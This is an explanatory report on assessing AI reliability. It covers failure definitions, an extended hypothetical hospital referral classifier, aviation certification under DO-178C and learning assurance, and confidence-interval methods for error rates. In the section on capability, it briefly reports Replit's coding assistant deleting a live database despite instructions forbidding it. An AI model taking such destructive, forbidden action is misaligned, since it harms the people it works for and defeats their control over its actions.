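# Assessing the Reliability of AI Systems: Definitions, Margins of Error, and Use in Safety and Liability Judgements

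## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it performs its intended function, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. Engineers first applied the idea to machinery and, since about 1970, have also applied it to software. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adopts that definition for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A failure is an output or action that departs from the intended function as defined before testing.

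A hypothetical hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a week from family doctors, and a program marks each one as urgent or routine. About 100 of the letters are truly urgent. The program fails when it marks an urgent letter as routine, because that patient then waits in the ordinary queue. In a test on 1,000 urgent letters, it failed 12 times. Whether that makes it reliable depends on several things the count doesn't show.

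### Accuracy, capability, robustness and safety

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a fixed set of test cases, and it describes only those cases. Reliability concerns future cases, in the mix that real users will supply. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the same distinction.

An accuracy score can also hide inconsistent answers to the same question. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) put the same multiple-choice questions to language models ten times, and called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At one setting, a small DeepSeek model got 48.5% of answers right and was consistent on 74% of the questions, while an even smaller IBM model got 46.5% right but was consistent on only about a quarter. Each model's overall score barely moved between runs, because newly wrong answers and newly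 right ones cancelled out. Three larger models were consistent on 87% to 99% of questions, so inconsistency seems to be mostly a problem with small models.

If the hospital's program were inconsistent, it could mark the same letter urgent on Monday and routine on Tuesday. Two programs can miss the same share of urgent letters even if only one is inconsistent. Having the program read each letter a second time catches some of the inconsistent program's misses, but none of a perfectly consistent program's. A consistent program can still be wrong. Mixtral, one of the larger models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested, was consistent on at least 98% of questions, but its answer was consistently wrong on 29% of all questions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that a model can misread restrictive wording the same way every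 time.

Capability is what a system can do when things go well. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They use "reliability" more broadly than this report does, to include consistency and robustness among other things. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A pocket calculator, by contrast, can do very little but almost never makes a mistake.

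Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or surroundings differ from the usual ones. A system can be reliable in its usual surroundings without being robust. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket but failed catastrophically on Ariane 5 because of a small change in the pattern of use. A system can also be robust but unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, so a system that is right half the time in both gets a perfect score.

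Safety concerns harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe. According to Daniels and Tudor, the flight-control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements led it to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. The software was reliable when measured against its specification. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue more generally, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, that accidents can come from parts that all work as specified but interact badly. Conversely, a railway signal whose electronics falter every week may harm nobody if it turns red each time.

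### What a reliability claim has to state

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Their worked example is self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They count any "disengagement", where the car leaves autonomous mode, as a failure, and treat crashes separately.

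The claim that a company's cars "failed 224 times" is untestable unless "failed" is defined. One critic could count crashes and another could count every jerk of the wheel, with no way to decide which was right. Even a clear definition has consequences that should be considered. For example, counting disengagements leaves out dangerous driving during which nobody took over.

Under the hospital's definition, a program that marked every letter urgent would never fail, but it would be useless, so the hospital needs a separate limit on how many routine letters the program may mark urgent. Pan and colleagues propose counting it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. That seems right for a single case, but a system that passed on every case would likewise have a perfect record, so any claim that the system is reliable must include how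 often it does this.

The operating conditions matter because the same software fails at different rates when it is used differently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, remark that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. If a maker claims reliability without stating the conditions, it can blame every failure on unusual use, and no observation could count against the claim.

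Evidence of reliability has to include how much a system was used as well as how often it failed. In the Californian records Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles driven (0.593 against Waymo's 0.083). Pan and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from collections of AI incident reports because the reports record failures but not the amount of use. Some claims of reliability have come with no evidence. One practitioner interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) named contractors who "said their software did not fail" as the greatest obstacle in the early days of the field.

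### What a learned program is "designed to do"

*Reliability*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, describes a reliable AI system as one that behaves exactly as its designers intended. It also acknowledges that AI systems lack the clear specification on which much of software reliability depends. With conventional software, someone can in principle write down the intended function before the code is written, but a learned program takes its behaviour from examples. Without a clear specification, it may be unclear what the designers intended.

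The hospital's written requirement might be that the program mark as urgent every letter that meets the hospital's criteria. The training objective, the score that training pushes the program to improve, might be how often its marks match those that staff gave to past letters. The people who use the program want patients with urgent needs to be seen soon.

A program can easily score well on its training objective and still fail the requirement. Since only 100 letters in 1,000 are urgent, a program that marks every letter routine is right 90% of the time but misses every urgent one. If staff habitually overlooked some warning sign in older patients, a program that learned to overlook it too would not score any lower in training. A program can also meet the requirement without serving the users' purpose. The criteria may omit a dangerous condition, or the program may correctly mark a letter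 urgent but send it to an inbox that nobody opens at weekends.

An assessor should judge a program against its written requirement rather than its training objective. The training objective is a means of building the program, and a program can score well on it for bad reasons. Two people can apply the written requirement to the same letter and compare their answers, but somebody first has to check the requirement against the program's purpose. Aviation shows why that check matters. Daniels and Tudor report that software built to the industry's DO-178B standard had never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to implement its requirements. In the accidents where software did play a part, they blame the requirements.

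The difficulty grows as the task becomes less precisely defined. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) defines the intended function of a text-generating system as producing trustworthy, factual, safe and contextually appropriate outputs. But someone must specify which outputs are inappropriate before a tester can count them as failures.

### Choosing a measure

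Littlewood and Strigini list several ways to express how dependable a system is, and treat the choice between them as a matter of judgement. Four of these ways cover most cases.

| Measure | Where it fits | The referral program |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand: the chance of failure on one occasion drawn at random from real use | Systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor | Marks about 1.2% of urgent letters routine |
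| Failure rate: expected failures per hour, mile or other unit of use | Systems in constant control of a dangerous process | Misses about 1.2 urgent letters a week |
| Chance of completing a mission without failure | Tasks with a natural beginning and end, such as a flight | Has about a 30% chance of getting through a week without a miss |
| Availability: the share of time the system is working | Services where a longer outage does more damage, such as a telephone exchange | Depends on breakdowns, which the test did not measure |

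A badly chosen measure of reliability can mislead even when its value is accurate. Flight-control electronics are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a failure rate per hour would make a long flight look much riskier than a short one. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest a rate per flight. They also doubt that total time out of service is enough for air traffic control, because many short outages are probably more dangerous than a few long ones.

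The first three measures can be converted into one another if the chance of failure is the same number *p* on every demand and one demand does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* demands without failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the referral program, that is 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 0.30. A program that handles 98.8% of urgent letters correctly will therefore miss at least one letter in about 70% of weeks.

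The failure probability also depends on what counts as a demand. The hospital sees the program's job as catching urgent letters, so it counts each urgent letter as a demand and gets a failure probability of 1.2%. A salesman could instead count all 1,000 letters in the week's post and report a failure rate of 0.12%, even though the same patients would be waiting in the wrong queue.

With these choices made, the hospital can write out its claim:

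> When this program reads an urgent referral letter, it has about a 1.2% chance of marking it routine. A letter is urgent if a panel of senior doctors, who have not seen the program's mark, judge that it meets the hospital's written criteria. The figure applies to letters from family doctors to this hospital, in the mix that arrived over the past year, and to the present version of the program, which reads each letter separately. The estimate comes from a random sample of 1,000 urgent letters from that year, of which the program marked 12 routine.

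### Whether probability applies to software at all

Some engineers would object to applying the word "reliability" to software. Software doesn't wear out as a bearing does. Its faults are there from the first day, and conventional software produces the same wrong answer every time it receives the same input under the same circumstances. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that to this extent software reliability is meaningless, because "software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". Michael Holloway objected to the word in a mailing-list exchange because it suggests either decay over time or randomness in which one of two identical components fails and the other does not, and conventional software shows neither. Martyn (2020) replied that the word was good enough, since statistics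 can establish failure rates to a sound level of confidence.

A program can fail at random even if nothing inside it is random, because, as Butler and Finelli explain, its inputs come from the outside world and are unpredictable. Bev Littlewood had been making this argument for thirty years by the time of a post that Jensen (2015) reproduces in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. The referral program, for example, gets some of the letters that a doctor might write wrong. The set of such letters may be fixed, but whether one arrives on a given day is a matter of chance. The program's probability of failure on demand is the proportion of urgent letters arriving in practice that belong to this set.

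Daniels and Tudor dispute the assumption that a program has the same chance of success on every run, which statisticians call a Bernoulli process when the runs are also independent. They imagine a program that adds one to a stored counter each time it runs and goes wrong when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day.

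Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that these examples violate the conditions for using the model. This is logically correct. Four years without a leap day are not a fair sample of the calendar, and a program's runs are not independent if a counter carries over from one to the next. In practice, though, an assessor who has not thought of leap days will believe that the conditions hold. I think the examples don't fully support either side. They suggest that the model is sound where its conditions are met, and that checking those conditions is part of the assessment. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs.

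The referral program is more like that interlock than the counter, since it reads each letter afresh. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues likewise restrict their method to language models that start every task in a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

Jensen raises a different doubt, based on experience with military systems. Failures in combat depend on one another and on what an opponent does, so Jensen argues that classical probability describes them poorly. This objection is strong wherever someone chooses inputs to make a system fail, but family doctors writing referral letters don't do that.

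Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, examine a position between the two camps, which is to estimate the probability that the software has no faults at all. Faultless software never fails, so the risk comes only from the chance that the software does have faults. If careful development justified 99% confidence in faultlessness, this would look like a strong case, though certifiers would still want some assurance about the other 1%. The approach doesn't apply to the hospital's program, which has already failed 12 times.

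The original objection is weaker still for many language models, because they contain randomness. Pinhanez and colleagues explain that such a model usually picks each next word or word fragment by a weighted random draw, and that a setting called temperature controls how much the draw can vary. Two identical copies can therefore mark the same letter differently, a behaviour that Holloway found missing from conventional software.

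### Margin of error, and what it leaves out

If letters arrive at random in real use, a test is a sample of that use, and a different sample could have given a different count. If the program's true failure probability were exactly 1.2%, one test on 1,000 urgent letters might produce 9 failures and the next 16. Statisticians call this variation sampling error.

A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated tests, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For 12 failures in 1,000, the interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 2.1%, and the hospital should add it to the written claim. The margin of error is the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval, here about 0.6 percentage points below and 0.9 above. The program may be missing anywhere from about one urgent letter a fortnight to about two a week.

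The 95% describes how often the method works. If a hundred assessors each drew their own 1,000 letters and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value, but no assessor could tell from the interval alone whether theirs did.

Testing more letters narrows the interval but does not reduce bias, which is an error that pushes every test in the same direction. Suppose the hospital had tested the program only on typed letters, but a fifth of its real urgent letters are handwritten. If the program misses 1.2% of the typed ones and 8% of the handwritten ones, its true failure probability is nearly 2.6%, which lies outside the interval. A test on 10,000 typed letters with the same share of failures would give an interval of about 1.0% to 1.4%, which is narrower but further from the true value.

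This is why Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operational use, which they add is not always easy to arrange. Drawing the letters at random from the real post makes the handwriting representative, but it does not correct for mistakes by the doctors on the panel. If they overlook the same warning sign as the staff whose marks trained the program, the letters that both groups overlook will not be marked urgent in the test, and the program's failures on them will not be counted.

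## Why learned software is harder to certify than conventional software

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the rules for its use. The hospital judged its referral program by running it and counting the misses. Authorities that certify conventional software rely much more on evidence about how people wrote it, such as which lines of code implement each requirement and who checked them. A trained network provides little of that evidence, because nobody wrote the part that sorts the letters. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, illustrates what is missing.

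### How DO-178C works

The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished DO-178C in 2011, updating DO-178B from 1992. A separate safety assessment first assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Software at higher levels must meet more objectives and undergo more thorough tests.

| Level | Worst effect of misbehaviour | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
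|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Every condition, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | No set amount |
| E | None | No objectives apply |

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument that the standard implies. At every level except E, the developer must show that the software's requirements correctly refine those of the whole system, and that the finished program satisfies them. From Level C upwards, the developer must also show the steps in between.

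Suppose that family doctors filled in a form instead of writing a letter, and a conventional program applied the hospital's criteria to it. One criterion might be that a patient over 60 with blood in the urine is urgent. A more detailed requirement would define age as completed years on the date of referral. A programmer would then write a line of code that compares the age with 60 and checks whether the box for blood is ticked. The developer would keep records, called trace data, that link the criterion to the detailed requirement, the line of code and the tests. A reviewer could use these records to find any criterion that the code doesn't implement and any code that no requirement calls for. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012) describes the aim as software that "implements requirements and nothing else".

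Reviewers also read the code. If the programmer wrote "60 or over" instead of "over 60", a reviewer can see the mistake. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author has to do some of this checking.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements. For the criterion above, a tester might try a 61-year-old patient with blood in the urine and expect the answer "urgent". This test runs the line, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a case where the answer is not "urgent", such as a 61-year-old without blood. For Level A, the tests must show that age and blood can each change the answer on their own, so the tester adds a 60-year-old with blood. Engineers call this Level A requirement modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

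Research for the FAA, America's aviation regulator, describes coverage as a measure of how complete the tests are, and as a way to help show that the code does nothing unintended. If a programmer had left in a line that marks every referral from one practice as routine, no test derived from the criteria would run it. The coverage report would show that the line had not been run, and somebody would have to explain it.

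### The same steps with a trained network

The hospital's real program still has a written requirement, but the hospital can't refine it much further, because nobody can list all the ways a doctor might describe blood in the urine. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a group that advises the US government on science, observes that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, so safety also depends on the assumption that an input lying between two examples should get an answer between theirs.

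A wrong rule can also fit the training examples as well as the right one does. The National Academies describe a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs, whereas a written requirement would have described the animals.

Traceability is an even bigger problem. Training adjusts a network's parameters, which are often millions of numbers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these numbers, which limits how far they can be linked to requirements. No parameter stands for "over 60". Each one affects a great many answers, in combination with a great many other parameters. If the network had learned to mark one practice's letters as routine, a reviewer could not trace the fault to a line of code.

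Code coverage is easy to achieve for a network, but it shows almost nothing about reliability, because a network with random parameters would score as well as a trained one. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, in the same order for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of the network to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage.

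Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, reports a view that the real benefit of MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) is that it forces developers to write very detailed requirements, because tests derived from those requirements must reach every part of the code. If that view is right, a neural network removes this pressure, because a single input covers all of its code however vague the requirements are.

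Testers of conventional software also use its code to decide which inputs they can leave out. If the answer changes between ages 60 and 61, they test both and can reasonably skip 75. With a network, nobody knows where the answer changes. Swapping "blood in the urine" for the medical term "haematuria" might change the mark. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example as an input very close to another that gets a different classification. Automated solvers can prove that none exists within a small region, but they don't scale to large models or to inputs with many dimensions. The National Academies conclude that verification has to fall back on testing.

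Dong and colleagues prefer estimating the proportion of inputs in a region that a system gets wrong to checking whether it gets any wrong, because every practical application tolerates some risk. Their approach suits the referral program, but it works less well for a system under attack, since an attacker needs only one input that makes the system fail.

### Deciding the right answer for a test

A test needs a way to decide whether the output was right, which testers call an oracle. The criterion itself gives the right answer for any patient when the program reads forms, but people have to judge the output of the program that reads letters, and they make mistakes and disagree. The National Academies list wrong labels and badly placed boxes among the errors people make when annotating training images, and a test set can contain the same errors.

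Suppose three senior doctors sit on the hospital's panel, and a letter counts as urgent if at least two of them say so. Suppose also that they split two to one on 40 of the 1,000 letters in the test, and that 8 of the program's 12 misses were among those 40. The program then missed 4 of the other 960 letters, or about 0.4%. The hospital could report 1.2% or 0.4%, depending on whether it includes the disputed letters, and the lower figure lies outside the confidence interval of 0.6% to 2.1%. Testing more letters wouldn't settle which figure to use. The test also left out every letter that only one doctor thought urgent.

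Dong and colleagues greatly reduce the labelling needed for testing by assuming that any input close enough to a labelled one has the same correct answer. However, any mistake in a label carries over to the inputs near it. The method also needs a sensible measure of closeness, which is hard to find for letters because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning, as when "no" is deleted from "no blood in the urine".

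The difficulty is much smaller where a network replaces an existing calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. In a case like that, engineers can use the slower algorithm to compute the right answer for as many test inputs as they like.

### What certifiers have put in place

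The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decided early on to move the checks from the code to the data and the learning. It said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it has not seen (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). Its answer is "learning assurance", which grew out of its work with the company Daedalean. This covers all the planned steps a developer takes to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and works on new inputs.

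Data requirements partly replace detailed written requirements. Before collecting data, the developer specifies what the data must contain and how accurate the labels must be, and later checks the data against that specification. The hospital might require letters from every practice, at least a fifth of them handwritten, with two doctors labelling each letter. The National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements for testing and collect its own data. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that suggests the requirements are sound.

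EASA also expects developers to document the whole process so that an auditor can trace each version of a model back to its data and training run. This restores some traceability. An investigator could find out which letters the program had learned from, but not why it marked a particular letter as routine.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list the other things a developer has to show. The model must perform well on independent data and stay stable when inputs change slightly. It must not get worse when it is converted to run on the onboard computers, which are smaller than the ones that trained it. The developer must also quantify how much worse the model could do on new inputs than on the data it has seen. This last requirement is hard enough that a research project, MLEAP, has been looking for practical ways to meet it.

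Certifiers also limit the conditions in which a system may be used, called its operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) treats defining this domain as central to learning assurance. A narrower domain means the data has to cover fewer situations. The hospital might restrict its program to letters that family doctors write in English about adults.

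The system then needs a way to enforce its limits. Ordinary code can check a patient's age, but other limits need judgement. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather. It may need computer vision to detect fog, and computer vision also makes mistakes. Unforeseen kinds of input are even harder to guard against, because developers usually train on any examples they collect, which means those examples no longer represent unforeseen inputs.

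Another safeguard is a monitor built from conventional software. It checks each output of the network against a fixed rule and switches to a safe fallback if the output breaks the rule. The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this approach, which engineers call run-time assurance, as one way of reducing risk. The approach is attractive because engineers can write the monitor line by line and certify it in the ordinary way.

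The hospital could add a monitor that marks a letter urgent whenever it contains a phrase such as "coughing up blood", whatever the network's answer. If 5 of the 12 missed letters contained such a phrase, the misses would fall to 7 in 1,000. But the monitor would also mark letters that mention "no history of coughing up blood" as urgent. A monitor catches only failures that somebody can describe with a rule, and the hospital uses a learned program because rules don't pick out all the urgent letters. Monitors are more useful where a simple physical limit defines the danger, such as a height below which an aircraft must not descend.

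### Where the aviation rules stood in late 2026

SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in early December 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December (EUROCAE, *WG-114* page). The target had been June 2026 in a 2025 committee presentation, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Supporting papers, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

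The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to Level C. It therefore excludes any learned function that could cause a crash. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would also accept no learned components at Levels A or B at first.

EASA's guidance was also unfinished. Its latest settled version, Issue 02 of a "concept paper", dates from March 2024 and covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. A proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, the agency also proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and still described them as a proposal in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial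 Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

The FAA has preferred to work case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence it would accept for the cruising-altitude network, a Level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. This caution is consistent with the National Academies' 2025 conclusion that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods give little weight to rare events.

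### How much conventional certification proves

Some engineers think the difference between certifying learned and conventional software is overstated. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker named Ford, who would verify each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whether or not the feature contains a neural network.

This view has much in its favour, because conventional certification judges the process more than the product. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C treats adequate processes as enough to justify confidence, and seldom explains why. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) was still discussing possible explanations for the effectiveness of DO-178B almost twenty years after the standard was published.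 Outside aviation, the results have been less impressive. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) judged that software certification schemes had a mixed record and that some were counterproductive.

Small changes in input can also make conventional software fail. The National Research Council contrasts software with physical objects, whose continuity lets engineers infer a lot from a few tests. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program with one mistyped comparison can fail only for patients aged exactly 60. In conventional software, unlike learned software, a reviewer can read the comparison that causes the failure.

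Learned software also has an advantage in testing. A tester of conventional software usually has to work out each expected result from the requirements. The developer of a learned program often has thousands of labelled examples already, and testing the program on one more takes almost no effort. The hospital's 12 misses in 1,000 are direct evidence of how well the program does its job, whereas DO-178C doesn't require an estimate of how often the software fails. The FAA appears to want more of this direct evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the draft ARP6983/ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

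These arguments are strongest where a few failures in a thousand are tolerable. For such uses, a large, representative test may be better evidence than a file of reviews. The arguments are much weaker at Levels A and B, where failures must be so rare that no practical number of tests could confirm the required rate. Conventional software at those levels has process evidence and a long record, including the absence of airliner losses that Daniels and Tudor report for DO-178B, but learning assurance does not yet have a comparable record.

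### Systems that go on learning

Everything so far assumes a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change once it is in use. Under continual learning, they keep changing as the system processes new data. If the referral program updated itself every night from that day's letters, the test in which it missed 12 letters would no longer describe the program in use the next morning. An update prompted by letters about skin conditions could change how the program marks letters about the heart, because both depend on the same parameters. Nobody could check most of the training data before approval, since it would not have been written yet. The program's mistakes could also reinforce themselves. If it marked an urgent letter as routine and nobody noticed, it would then learn from that letter as an example of a routine one.

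## Estimating the error rate and its margin from a test

An assessor can estimate a frozen program's failure probability by running it on cases with known answers. The assessor draws test cases that resemble real use, fixes the scoring rule, counts the failures, computes an interval, and reports the result with its assumptions. The worst mistakes usually come from the choice of cases or from errors in the answer key, and they do not show up in the interval, whichever formula is used.

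### Drawing the cases and fixing the rule

The hospital wants 1,000 urgent letters like the ones it will receive. Since one letter in ten is urgent, the panel has to read about 10,000 letters, drawn at random from the post, to find them. Drawing only from letters that staff had already marked urgent would take less work but leave out every urgent letter that staff overlooked, and the program may well overlook the same ones.

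As with the handwritten letters, the result depends on the mix of cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs and is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% in a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs. For Germany's real mix of cats and dogs, the figure is 90.7%. Wiesbrock also warns against taking failure rates from combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of conditions with few tests, because it can give a rare combination as much weight as a common one.

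Evaluators have to set the scoring rule before they see the results. *Best Practice* (2026) asks them to define precisely what they are measuring before they start. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies they run. The hospital must decide how to count the letters on which its doctors disagree, and whether the program fails if it returns no mark for an unreadable scan. If the hospital decides afterwards, it can choose whichever rule gives the lower error count.

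The number of letters depends on the margin of error the hospital wants. For a margin of *d* on either side, it needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

letters, where *p* is a guess at the failure probability. With a guess of 1.2% and a margin of 0.3 percentage points, that is about 5,060 urgent letters, nearly a year's supply. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

### Turning the count into an interval

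If each letter drawn has the same chance *p* of being one the program misses, and the draws are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* misses in *n* letters is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters out of *n*. At a true failure probability of 1.2%, a test on 1,000 letters gives exactly 12 misses about 11.5% of the time. A confidence interval works in the other direction, from the observed count to the values of *p* that could plausibly have produced it.

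The interval in most textbooks relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Writing *p̂* for the observed share of failures, the normal interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The square root of the estimate's variance is the standard error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the true value. For 12 misses in 1,000, it is 0.34 percentage points.

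The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that *p* instead of from the estimate. With *z* = 1.96, this works out as

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the value of *p* that gives a 2.5% chance of 12 or more misses, and its upper end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of 12 or fewer.

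| Method | 12 misses in 1,000 | 1 miss in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.53% to 1.87% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| Wilson | 0.69% to 2.09% | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| Exact | 0.62% to 2.09% | 0.003% to 0.56% |

The normal interval does badly with small counts because it is symmetric and the binomial distribution is not. A program that misses 12 letters on average can miss 25 in one test, but the count can't fall below zero. The interval's width also depends on the estimate, so a lucky test gives an interval that is both too low and too narrow. If the true miss rate is 1.2%, the normal interval from 1,000 letters fails to contain it in 5.6% of tests, which is close to the intended 5%. But in four out of five of those failures, the whole interval lies below the true rate, so the program looks safer than it is. If a test finds no misses, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

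Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged language model developers to report standard errors with their scores, which few did, and recommended the normal interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, replied that this interval is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which are increasingly common because expert-written questions are expensive. They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals, which use the test results to update a prior, a distribution describing what the assessor believed before the test. With a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, the hospital's 12 misses give a Bayesian interval of 0.7% to 2.1%, almost the same as the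 Wilson interval.

Miller and Bowyer's group agree about tests with thousands of questions but disagree about how many questions make a test "large". For a reliable system, the number of failures is a better guide to this than the number of questions. The 92.5% is an average over models of every quality, from useless to perfect. If the referral program's true failure probability is 1.2%, a test on 100 letters finds no misses 30% of the time, so the normal interval contains the true value only about 70% of the time. Since the Wilson and exact intervals take no extra work, there is little reason to use the normal one here. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. For a safety claim, the exact interval's guarantee of at least 95% coverage seems worth having, especially as the upper ends of the two intervals barely differ.

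### Weighting by the operational profile

Sometimes an assessor deliberately tests a different mix from the real one. Suppose the hospital wanted a good look at scanned letters, which are harder to read, and made them half of its test. The program missed 10 of the 500 scanned letters, or 2%, and 2 of the 500 typed ones, or 0.4%. If only 20% of the urgent letters in real use are scanned, the estimate should be

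0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.72%

rather than 1.2%. The weights come from the operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand met in real use and how often each occurs.

The weighted estimate needs its own interval. Typed letters have most of the weight, but the test found only two misses among them, so their failure rate is poorly known. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two kinds of letter gives about 0.4% to 1.6%. Weighting can't correct for kinds of letter that the test left out, such as letters in another language.

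The hospital may not know its profile exactly. If a share *w* of urgent letters is scanned, the estimate is 0.4% + 1.6% × *w*. An assessor who knows only that the share is between 10% and 40% can report estimates from 0.56% to 1.04%, before allowing for sampling error. An assessor who knows nothing about the share must allow for anything from 0.4% to 2%.

Measuring the profile usually takes little work, since counting scans is much easier than having three doctors judge each letter. If the hospital takes 200 urgent letters at random from its post and finds that 40 are scanned, the remaining uncertainty about the share of scans raises the standard error of the weighted estimate only from 0.258 to 0.262 points.

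Profiles are harder to write when many conditions matter. Wiesbrock describes automatic trains that must detect obstacles on the track, a task affected by weather, season, signals and road crossings. Nobody can list the probability of every combination. In Wiesbrock's method, experts give the probability of each condition separately, along with rules for how conditions depend on one another, for example that summers are warmer than winters. Software then calculates the probabilities of the combinations and draws test cases from them. The customer can check the profile before testing starts, as part of the requirements.

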